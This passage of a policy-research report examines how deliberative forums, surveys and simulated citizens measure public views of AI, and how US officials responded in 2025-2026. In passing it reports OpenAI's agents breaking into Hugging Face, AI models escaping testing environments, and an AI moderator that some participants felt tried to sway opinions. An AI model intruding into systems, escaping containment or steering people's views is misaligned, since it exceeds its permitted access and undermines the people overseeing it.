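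Participants mostly learned what terms mean. Americans' understanding of how models learn improved a little, but even at the end, hardly anyone in either country knew what data the models use. This knowledge is unlikely to have made AI seem more beneficial, especially since one of the terms they learned names a common fault. The lab could test the learning explanation by checking whether the participants who gained the most knowledge also became the most favorable toward AI.

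Siu's point about newcomers also fits another explanation, that people unfamiliar with a subject shift their views in whatever direction the event encourages. At the Harvard talk on extinction risk, people who had heard little about the arguments became the most worried. At Stanford's forums, newcomers became more favorable toward AI. Both groups learned something about AI, but the Harvard audience heard an argument that it could cause extinction, while the Stanford participants discussed how chatbots should behave.

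So the agenda probably mattered, though the 2025 briefings covered the technology's limitations as well as its uses. In 2023, the statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement with it rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants in the 2024 forum, however, became more likely to agree that AI agents save companies time and help people be creative, and less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

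Participants also used AI more. The share of Americans who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% over the 2023 forum, and in Turkey the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% in 2024. Some people may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot and found it useful. The 2025 event itself exposed participants to AI, since an AI-assisted platform moderated the discussions and participants could question a chatbot about the briefing. More than half of the Americans and 85% of the Indians used the chatbot. Most participants valued the event, but 20% of the Americans and 51% of the Indians agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

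Part of the rise may come from people who had no opinion at first. American support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose by 7.3 points during the 2025 forum, but the average rating barely moved and the share without an opinion fell by 7.4 points. If the positive-impact figure counts people without an opinion in its total, people forming an opinion could account for much of its 9-point rise, even if nobody dropped a negative view.

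Participants also became stricter about particular uses. Among American participants, opposition to glasses that automatically decide when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and opposition to having no rules for using glasses in public rose from 47.9% to 64.5%. Meta reports that participants in the Industry-Wide Forum were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent needed their final approval. People who spend a weekend discussing safeguards may well feel better about a technology because they now imagine it with those safeguards. If so, the forums' final figures reflect opinions of AI that is better regulated than the AI people actually have.

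The control groups could show whether the news or answering twice caused some of the rise. Chang and colleagues compared the 2023 groups on 36 proposals about chatbots. For the United States, they found a significant effect of deliberation on only four, when chance would produce about two. Support for one of the four, which was about chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, also fell in the control group, which didn't deliberate. The lab's 2025 reports compare participants with the control group only before the event, so they can't show how much of the rise in positive views came from deliberating.

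If every forum added the same 7 points of bias toward AI, the bias would cancel out when researchers compared one year with the next. But the American rise was 4.6 points in one forum and 9.0 in the other, and the briefing changed from chatbots to glasses in between, so nobody can tell how much of the change in considered opinion came from the public and how much from the briefing.

### A national deliberation and the Maryland surveys

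The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 deliberation dealt with regulation, which is closer to the concerns that ordinary polls measure, though it excluded generative AI. The lab compared 202 participants from across the country with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado with a control group of 67. A single deliberation can't show how views change over time, but this one could be the first measurement in a series.

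A repeat study of the same size could detect only large changes in opinion. Near 50%, the national result would have to change by about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the Colorado result by about 19. The questions would also need some rewriting because Colorado has replaced the law that participants discussed.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports on a survey that falls between a poll and a deliberation. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, 1,202 adults from opt-in panels spent about 20 minutes answering it. The survey began with background on AI's benefits and dangers, including some experts' fear that highly autonomous systems could become uncontrollable and others' view that this fear is exaggerated. Respondents then considered a proposal that would require testing of new AI programs that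 make important decisions about people, and would allow programs that failed to be kept off the market.

Before giving a verdict, participants rated ten arguments, five on each side. Each argument for testing convinced between 77% and 84% of them, and each argument against it convinced between 59% and 69%. The shares convinced by the first argument for testing and the first argument against it add up to 143%, so at least 43% found both convincing. People weren't just rejecting whatever contradicted their side. In the end, 79% favored the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

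This survey is better evidence than an ordinary poll of what people think after hearing objections. Unlike the Stanford forums, though, it didn't ask respondents for their view of the proposal before they read the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The arguments for testing were also more vivid. One described software that had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the arguments against testing were mostly general warnings about cost, delay and bureaucracy.

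Later surveys suggest that the briefing may not have been essential. In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation polled competitive states and congressional districts on AI, giving people only a short introduction before asking whether they favored or opposed each proposal (*Common Ground in the Battleground?*, 2026). *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all of these places every AI proposal had the support of two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans. But the program had chosen its questions because earlier surveys with briefings had found support in both parties (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026), so it would probably have left out proposals that arguments had made less popular.

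The Maryland format's one advantage for measuring change is its sample size. Two surveys of 1,202 people each could detect a change of about 4 percentage points in a result near 50%, before accounting for weighting. The program could also measure people's initial opinions in the same week by asking a random half of each sample for a verdict before presenting the arguments.

### A better test

A proper test would keep Stanford's before-and-after design but make the results comparable between years. Organizers would draw a new probability sample each time and tell people the exact topic only after they had agreed to come, so that a round about glasses didn't attract different volunteers from a round about chatbots. Every round would include the same few questions about concern, such as Pew's and one about losing control of AI. The control group would also answer these questions, as would respondents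 to an ordinary national poll in the same weeks, because people who volunteer for a control group aren't typical of the public either.

The briefing has to change as the technology does, but organizers can measure the effect of each update. They could give a random half of the participants the previous round's briefing and the other half an updated one. If only the group with the updated briefing is more worried than participants were in the last round, the new information is the likely cause. If both groups are more worried, the change probably happened before the deliberation began.

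Each round would need many more participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the 4.4 points in the American results. It would need between about 1,000 and 1,800, depending on how much the change in people's views varies from person to person.

The harder task is deciding what result would count as success. If a serious accident made both the public and the participants more worried, the participants might be responding to the evidence, or both groups might be reacting to the same headlines. It would be more revealing if their views diverged. For example, if researchers found a dangerous new ability in AI models and the news barely covered it, participants who heard about it from experts should become more worried while the public stayed the same. To keep anyone from interpreting the results to suit themselves afterward, a group of experts who disagree about AI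 risk could state before each round which recent developments ought to change an informed person's mind, and in which direction.

Siu said that the lab would hold another Industry-Wide Forum on agents in 2026, which could provide a partial test. If the lab repeats the questions from November 2025, it can compare considered opinion about agents before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. With about 250 people from each country, as in 2025, opinion near 50% in a country would have to move by about 9 points for the change to be unlikely to be due to chance.

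## Can deliberation be repeated often enough?

Stanford's forums with Meta took place about once a year, so they would miss a scare that lasted from July to October. To detect such changes, organizers would have to hold deliberations more often or at shorter notice. Some have saved time by letting anyone sign up, keeping the same members for several rounds, or giving part of the work to AI models, but the participants then tend to be less like the public or to spend less time on the subject.

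### California's open invitation

On 7 May 2026, California asked all its residents how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what the government should do about it. The consultation was the third project of Engaged California, a state program modeled on digital consultations in Taiwan. The first two gathered ideas from people affected by the Los Angeles fires and from about 1,450 state employees.

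Any resident could fill in the questionnaire, which closed on 2 July. According to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*, the state would then hold a lottery among participants who had volunteered for small online discussion groups. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) adds that these groups were meant to reflect the state's workforce. The report came out on 13 October, five months after the launch. The results of Meta's 2023 forum took about that long to appear after the forum had ended, so the open invitation saved some time but not much.

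Engaged California counted 2,706 participants, in a state of about 39 million people. Most of them gave only a first opinion and didn't join the discussions. The lottery couldn't correct for the open sign-up, because it chose only among volunteers. A translator who has lost clients to AI and a programmer who loves it both have a reason to answer a questionnaire about AI and work, but someone with no strong view probably won't. Officials had a dashboard that showed which regions and industries they were missing, according to GovTech's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, but it would be much harder to see which opinions were missing.

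California has held a more representative deliberation before, a deliberative poll described in *California Considers*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Engaged California reached more people than most deliberative polls do, but its results are weaker evidence of what other Californians would think.

Three themes drew the most support, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026):

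- holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause
- protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources
- setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely

None of these themes is mainly about jobs, although the questionnaire was. This favors open questions, which let people raise what the organizers didn't ask about. The themes also differ from the worries Carnegie Endowment (2025) found in its survey of Californians the previous October, where privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity were especially common. But Carnegie asked about risks and the state asked what government should do, so the difference doesn't show that Californians changed their minds.

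The questionnaire closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the report appeared after the September warnings. A reader in October could easily have mistaken the report for the public's response to both.

The state had promised to use the results. An executive order of 21 May told departments to incorporate them "to the extent practicable". On 18 November the governor released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The proposals listed in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) fit the themes of accountability and safe use but don't deal with AI's demand for resources. The announcement credits four outside experts and the state's emergency office with advice, and cites dozens of recent incidents in which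 AI models escaped testing environments. The state might well have made the same proposals without asking the public.

A new law makes the program permanent from January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the secretary of government operations can choose topics, but outside funders can't. Each topic must be a clear problem on which the state could act, and the state must report each year on whether it carried out earlier recommendations. These rules suit a consultation on, say, data centers better than they suit tracking public attention, because they don't require the state to return to a topic, and "how worried are people about AI?" may not count as a clear problem on which the state could act.

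### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions about AI online, add their own views and vote on other people's. CIP reports that the ninth round, about AI and democracy, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. When asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them.

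CIP warns readers not to treat this as a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. Most lived in cities and were familiar with digital technology, and 67% were under 35. The average country had only 16 participants, so CIP aimed to describe regional patterns rather than opinion in each country.

The format is much faster than a deliberative poll because nobody has to recruit a random sample or set aside a weekend. Unlike in an ordinary poll, participants see other people's reasons, but voting on strangers' comments is much less demanding than defending a view to strangers.

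Nine rounds could make a useful series if CIP repeated some questions in every round, but the subject changes. Another round, described in CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, asked how far people would trust AI agents and what trade-offs they would accept. CIP's accounts of these two rounds don't compare any answer with an earlier one, so they don't show whether opinions changed.

Changes in the answers to a repeated question would also need careful interpretation. Even if the samples were random, with 1,100 people in each round the margin of error for a change would be about 4 percentage points. A different mix of countries can also change the overall result by itself. Suppose 60% of people in one region and 40% in another are worried about AI. If the first region's share of participants grew from 30% to 50%, overall worry would rise from 46% to 50%, although nobody had become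 more worried. Weighting every round to the same mix of regions would fix this, but it wouldn't make the participants typical of the people in their region.

The round on agents suggests a better use for the format. CIP developed the round with the Industry-Wide Forum and announced it before the forum's participants met. A quick round could show which questions divide people, and a better sample of people could then examine those questions in a slower deliberation.

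### Members who stop resembling the public

A standing citizens' council already has members when something happens, so organizers don't have to spend months recruiting them. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community created one in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and follow up on recommendations, while separate assemblies, each with new members chosen by lottery, discuss the subjects.

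Researchers can also keep a panel, brief its members at intervals and interview them each time. This makes small changes easier to detect, since most people's answers resemble the ones they gave before. If *r* is the correlation between a member's answers in two rounds, and a share *p* of *n* members holds a view both times, the margin of error for a change is about

1.96 × √( 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n )

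If the same 300 members are polled twice, with opinion near 50% and a correlation of 0.7 between their two answers, the margin of error on the change in opinion is 4.4 points. With two separate groups of 300, it would be 8 points.

Repeating deliberation with the same people is a problem because they learn. By their fourth briefing on AI, they would know far more than a newcomer, and they might want to stay consistent with what they told the group last time. A year after a single weekend of deliberation in Dallas in 2019, the voters who took part were still following politics more closely than the control group. A panel that met every few months would probably change more. Its later answers would come from a small group of amateur experts, but the purpose was to find out what an ordinary person would think after studying the subject once.

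Members also leave, and those who care about the subject are more likely to stay. Suppose half of a panel is worried about AI. If 10% of the worried members and 25% of the others drop out before each new round, 63% of those left after three new rounds will be worried, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Organizers can replace a third of the panel's members each time and compare newcomers with veterans. If the two groups differ, experience on the panel is a likely cause. But a panel of 300 would have 100 newcomers and 200 veterans, and the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 12 percentage points, so veterans' views could change substantially before anyone could be sure of it.

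It is better to keep a list of people who have agreed to deliberate but haven't yet done so. Organizers could invite some of them at short notice, which would save most of the recruitment time, and use each person only once, so that nobody becomes an experienced deliberator. They would need to renew the list regularly as people moved or lost interest.

### AI moderators and summaries

AI can speed up two slow parts of deliberation by moderating many small groups at once and reading what participants wrote. Engaged California uses a language model to sort comments into themes, and staff can ask it about them in plain language. In the project for state employees, the program grouped more than 2,500 ideas into 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

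In British experiments published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred group statements written by a language model to those written by human mediators. This is encouraging, but people can like a clear and agreeable statement that leaves out part of what they said. The moderator can also influence the discussion. Some participants in Stanford's 2025 forum with Meta thought the AI-assisted platform had tried to do this.

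If organizers repeat a deliberation each year with a newer model, the themes may also change because the model sorts comments differently. The Office of Data and Innovation records its prompts and model versions, and California publishes the raw data, so researchers could run the old comments through the new model and see how much of the change remained.

AI moderation may also put people off. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025, using an online panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks, such as checking facts or summarizing contributions, of which three were randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. When an AI would do the task, people were less interested in joining the discussion and expected it to be worse.

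The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, so it is a bigger problem for a deliberation about AI than for one about pensions. An AI moderator would discourage the people whose concern the organizers want to measure, and the remaining participants would seem less worried than the public. Organizers could reduce the bias by inviting people before telling them who would moderate, or by matching participants to the population on their attitudes to AI. The first seems hard to defend, since people should know what they are agreeing to.

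The Germans were reacting to short descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after trying what was described. Participants in CIP's ninth round were more favorable to AI, and 38% said people should use it to find common ground "whenever it might be useful". But they were young people who already did tasks online, so the German sample is the better guide to who would accept an invitation.

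### Simulated citizens

A government could repeat a deliberation every night if AI agents could stand in for the participants. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers had released the records of the first survey, so agents could be built to resemble actual respondents.

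Jang and colleagues created 498 agents with each of six language models, giving each agent one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. Then they debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real participants | Lowest of the six models | Highest of the six models |
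|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% | 89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% | 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% | 49.1% |

The agents' starting opinions differed significantly from the real participants' in five of the six models. Reading the arguments made the real participants slightly more favorable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favorable in five of the six models. After the discussion, a majority of agents in all six models favored halting construction, while the real participants recommended resuming it.

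The debates looked convincing because the agents replied to each other, gave reasons for both sides and often switched positions. But when Jang and colleagues reran the test with agents that could see only their own earlier statements, the final results were within 9 points of those from the debates. Much of the movement therefore did not come from hearing other views. Agents were also less likely to switch sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no source.

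The comparison was a little unfair to the agents, because the real participants had three days with experts and moderators, and each agent was based on only five facts about a person. Still, the agents' first-stage errors came before any discussion. Agents built from census-style profiles did no better on ordinary Korean surveys. With the main model, their answers differed from those of the same groups of real people by an average of 29 points.

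Jang and colleagues suggest using such agents to bring out arguments rather than to predict opinion. That could shorten preparation for a real deliberation. After an incident, organizers could use simulated debates to collect arguments for the briefing, and people who disagree about AI risk could check that nothing important was missing.

### A workable schedule

Ordinary surveys are faster than deliberation but less informative, so a sensible schedule would use surveys to follow the public's mood and hold deliberations less often. The table gives one such schedule for a country the size of the United States. The margins of error assume opinion is near 50% and don't account for weighting.

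| | When | People | Margin for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability survey | Every month | 1,000 each time | 4.4 points between months, 2.5 between quarters |
| Main deliberation | The same month every year | 800, all new | 4.9 points between years |
| Extra deliberation | Within about six weeks of a major event | 400, all new | 6.0 points since the last main one |

Interviewers for the monthly survey could also recruit participants by asking each respondent whether they would spend a weekend discussing a public issue, without naming AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, about a third of the people interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited took part. At those rates, 12,000 survey respondents a year would produce about 4,000 willing people. About 3,100 of them would have to be invited to fill the two deliberations, leaving 900 for control groups. But YouGov's panelists had already volunteered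 for surveys, and a random sample might be less willing. If only half as many were interested, the list would supply fewer than 800 participants in total and no control group, so the survey would have to be larger.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a major event. A simple rule would be to hold an extra deliberation whenever the survey result changes by more than its margin of error. But each monthly comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in twelve roughly independent comparisons is about 46%. The rule would also miss a serious development that the news barely covered. A group of experts who disagree about AI risk should therefore also be able to call an extra deliberation, under criteria they publish in advance.

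In 2026, this schedule could have allowed a deliberation in early September, after the intrusions at Hugging Face and before AI companies called for a slowdown. Comparing it with a main deliberation that spring would have shown how informed people reacted to the agents' actions before the warnings could affect their views. A second extra deliberation in October could have covered the warnings, but would have needed another 400 people.

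Each year would require paying for 12,000 survey interviews and 1,200 participants' weekends, as well as briefings, moderators and the control groups' surveys. California's estimates cover very little of this. In *AB 2103* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Appropriations expected the Office of Data and Innovation to run Engaged California within its existing budget, and said that other agencies' work could plausibly cost more than $150,000 a year. Those agencies would do outreach and supply data, not recruit a random sample.

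The funder should set aside money in advance for an extra deliberation after an incident. Under California's new law, Engaged California can start a deliberation only if the legislature has funded the program, another state body pays, or the governor has proclaimed a state of emergency. If officials had to find the money after an incident, the six weeks could easily pass before they sent the first invitation.

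## Which public signals do policymakers answer?

A deliberation held six weeks after an incident, like an ordinary poll, helps only if officials use the result. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) reports that in April 2025, 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including majorities in both parties. Twenty months later, Congress still hadn't passed a law regulating the most advanced AI. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of when governments act on what the public wants, and recent American decisions about AI allow a rough comparison of them.

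### The thermostat and the policy window

In 1995 Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for more heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, define the public's relative preference as

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want and P is the amount they have. If R is positive, people want more. Governments respond to the previous year's R, and respond more strongly when the issue is salient:

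change in policy = ρ + β × S × R + other causes

Here S is salience, from 0 to 1, and β is how strongly the government responds. The constant ρ is the change that would happen anyway, and the other causes include which party governs.

As an invented example, suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 out of 10 but have rules with a strictness of 3, so the gap R is 4. Let β be 0.5 and ignore the other terms. If S is 1, the rules get 2 points stricter the next year, which halves the gap. If S is 0.1, they get only 0.2 points stricter. Large majorities for regulation can therefore have little effect if few people care much about it. The "most important problem" question essentially measures S × R, so Gallup's very low figure for technology predicts a weak response from Washington.

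Demand for regulation is different from concern. Someone who fears AI but thinks the current rules are strict enough has an R of zero. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and majorities in both parties said it had. This question is closer to R than Pew's question about concern.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a different account in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain, he thought that three "streams" have to meet before policy changes much:

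- **Problem.** Officials start paying attention to a problem, often after a dramatic event.
- **Policy.** A workable proposal already exists, because specialists have spent years revising it until enough people can accept it.
- **Politics.** Officials have a motive and an opportunity to adopt the proposal, perhaps after an election or a shift in what they take to be the national mood.

The streams meet during a "window of opportunity", but most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts faster than people can draft laws, so advocates prepare proposals in advance and wait for a suitable problem. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably.

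The thermostat model predicts that policy follows public demand, at least on salient issues. Kingdon's account predicts long delays even when demand is high, then sudden change whose content depends on which proposals are ready. Public opinion still matters in his account, but officials respond to their impression of the national mood, which they might get from lobbyists or party colleagues instead of polls.

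Both accounts are hard to test. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis's *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* acknowledges the criticism that researchers apply Kingdon's terms loosely, and almost any new law can look afterward like the product of a window. Soroka and Wlezien warn that politicians and the public may both be responding to something else, such as an accident. They also tested their model on government spending, which has a natural unit that AI regulation lacks. A handful of decisions is too few to estimate β, but it can show whether opinion came first, who else was pushing for the same result, and whether officials decided differently when opinion was the same.

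### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, suggested a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans put it in President Trump's tax and spending bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

Most voters opposed the AI regulation moratorium before it was voted down. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reported an 18 June poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, in which 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported 70% opposition in May. But the group was campaigning against the moratorium, and its question mentioned the danger of losing protections for children, so the 55% figure is a better guide.

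The 99–1 result makes the outcome look more certain than it was. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal within 24 hours, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if she had stuck with it, and then voted against his own provision. Public opinion can't have changed overnight. Many senators probably joined the winning side once the moratorium had clearly lost, so the margin is a poor measure of how much public pressure they felt.

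The most visible pressure against the AI moratorium came from state officials, who had something to lose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal grants, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents warned states they could lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund, not just the $500 million set aside for AI. Governors would therefore have had reason to object even if their voters had been indifferent.

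Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies lobbied for the AI moratorium and made it their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). White House advisers also supported it, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. The vote is good evidence that industry doesn't always win, but weaker evidence that public concern decided the result. Eichen and colleagues, whose poll found support for regulation, don't settle why senators voted as they did.

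Public opinion probably still helped defeat the moratorium. A governor who defends a popular position takes little risk, and so does a senator who breaks with her party to support it. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress, and their letter was harder to dismiss than a poll result. But nobody can show that the moratorium would have survived if the polls had been evenly split.

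### The same opinion, different decisions

Continued attempts to block state laws provide a better test. Toscano and Bailey's think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, polled voters again in September and November 2025. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), published on 21 November, reported that 57% opposed blocking state rules through the annual defense bill and 19% supported it. The results were almost the same as in June despite the new wording, but the decisions that followed were different.

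| Attempt to limit state AI laws | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, July 2025 | Senate | Removed by 99–1 |
| Provision for the defense bill, late 2025 | Congress | Left out |
| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | President Trump | Signed |
| Three-year block in a House draft, June 2026 | Congress | Not law by 4 December 2026 |

Trump signed his order 20 days after the November poll came out. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) notes that the order followed the two failed attempts in Congress, and that officials of both parties objected. If opinion was nearly constant, it can't explain why Congress refused and the president went ahead. A simpler explanation is the number of people who had to agree. A moratorium needs majorities in both chambers, including members from states whose laws it would block, while a president can sign an executive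 order alone.

An order can also do less than a law. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that this one didn't itself cancel any state law. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. The White House had also said it wouldn't target laws protecting children and consumers. Opponents of the moratorium had emphasized those protections, so the White House may have learned that these laws were too popular to attack. It may equally have wanted to avoid another fight with governors.

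States responded more as the thermostat model predicts. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans wrote some of them. In June the Illinois legislature sent the governor a bill it had passed almost unanimously. The bill would require developers of large models to plan for catastrophes and hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own policies.

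But the content of these bills fits Kingdon's account better. Illinois started from laws that California and New York had already passed, and added the audits. After governors vetoed or blocked broader bills, such as those holding developers responsible for biased systems, many states came back with narrower ones, a process Kingdon called "softening". Public opinion may explain why legislators wanted to act, but what they did is explained by the existing state laws and the earlier vetoes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether states with more worried voters acted sooner than similar states with less worried ones.

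The dispute was still going on at the end of 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

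The timing suggests that incidents and company appeals mattered more than any change in opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, about the same as in 2023 |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development, and other company heads soon back him |
| 17–20 September | A Reuters/Ipsos poll finds a 3-point rise since August in the share who see a negative impact, within the margin of error |
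| 29 September | Trump and the companies sign the accord |

Most Americans had wanted stricter regulation for well over a year without getting an accord, so the level of concern can't explain why one appeared that week. The warnings came only 17 days before the signing. Private lobbying might have started much earlier, but it leaves fewer public records than polls do.

High public concern could still have been necessary, because a president who promoted AI might have ignored the companies if the public had been relaxed about it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at the White House about building public confidence that the technology works as intended. This suggests that at least one signer had public opinion in mind, though a chief executive would probably say this at such an event anyway.

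The public's preferences had less influence on what the accord contained. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Most Americans told pollsters that week that AI was developing too fast. In a December 2025 survey described in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), they had also preferred government authority to company self-regulation. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), Trump promoted new data centers alongside the accord, despite growing opposition to them.

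Kingdon's account explains this combination fairly well. The July intrusions and the September warnings made AI safety a problem the White House had to address. Audits were an available solution, since Illinois legislators had passed a requirement for them months earlier. Politics then limited the result to what both the president and the companies would sign. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, so even the companies' appeal only partly succeeded.

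In December the administration added deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The November outages and the Republicans' midterm losses had already happened, and either could have added pressure. But the promised audits needed a starting date at some point, so the deadlines may just have been the next step.

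The accord also allows a test of the other half of the thermostat, in which the public reacts to policy. If people noticed the accord and thought it was enough, fewer should say in 2027 that the government has done too little. If the share stays the same, they may have found the accord inadequate or never heard of it. Hiaeshutter-Rice, Soroka and Wlezien explain in *Freedom of the Press and Public Responsiveness* that people respond less to policy when an issue has low salience, or when several levels of government act at once and send a confusing signal. American AI policy has both problems. Pollsters should therefore also ask whether people have heard of the accord, and compare the answers of those who have and those who haven't.

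### Three proposals in Congress

By the end of 2026, members of Congress had prepared proposals for binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
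- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None had become law by 4 December 2026. Most voters in both parties support a government review before release, so the MONITOR Act is close to what the public says it wants. Some in the industry also wanted binding rules. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading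 companies shape the rules in their own favor.

The overlap between Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act makes public influence harder to isolate. If Congress passes such a law, voters, companies and safety researchers can all say they asked for it. The similarity may not come from lobbying, because specialists had been discussing evaluators and licenses for years, and the plan and the Act could both have drawn on their ideas.

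One provision did change in the direction that polls favored. In June, Trahan worked with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described. By December, her FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. But her change has several plausible causes, because members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft in June, and the July intrusions and September warnings followed. Opposition to blocking state laws was already strong a year before she worked on the draft, which suggests that polls alone weren't enough to deter her.

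Both models can explain why Congress hasn't acted: under the thermostat model, AI's salience is too low, while under Kingdon's, there was a problem and a proposal but no political opportunity. They may predict different things in 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterms, but that Democrats will hold both chambers from January. If Congress passes one of these bills while few voters call AI a priority, the change in control will be the more likely cause. If the bills stay stuck until more voters call AI a priority, that would better fit the thermostat model. Trump could veto any of them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him, so a blocked bill wouldn't show that Congress had ignored the public.

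### The votes on data centers

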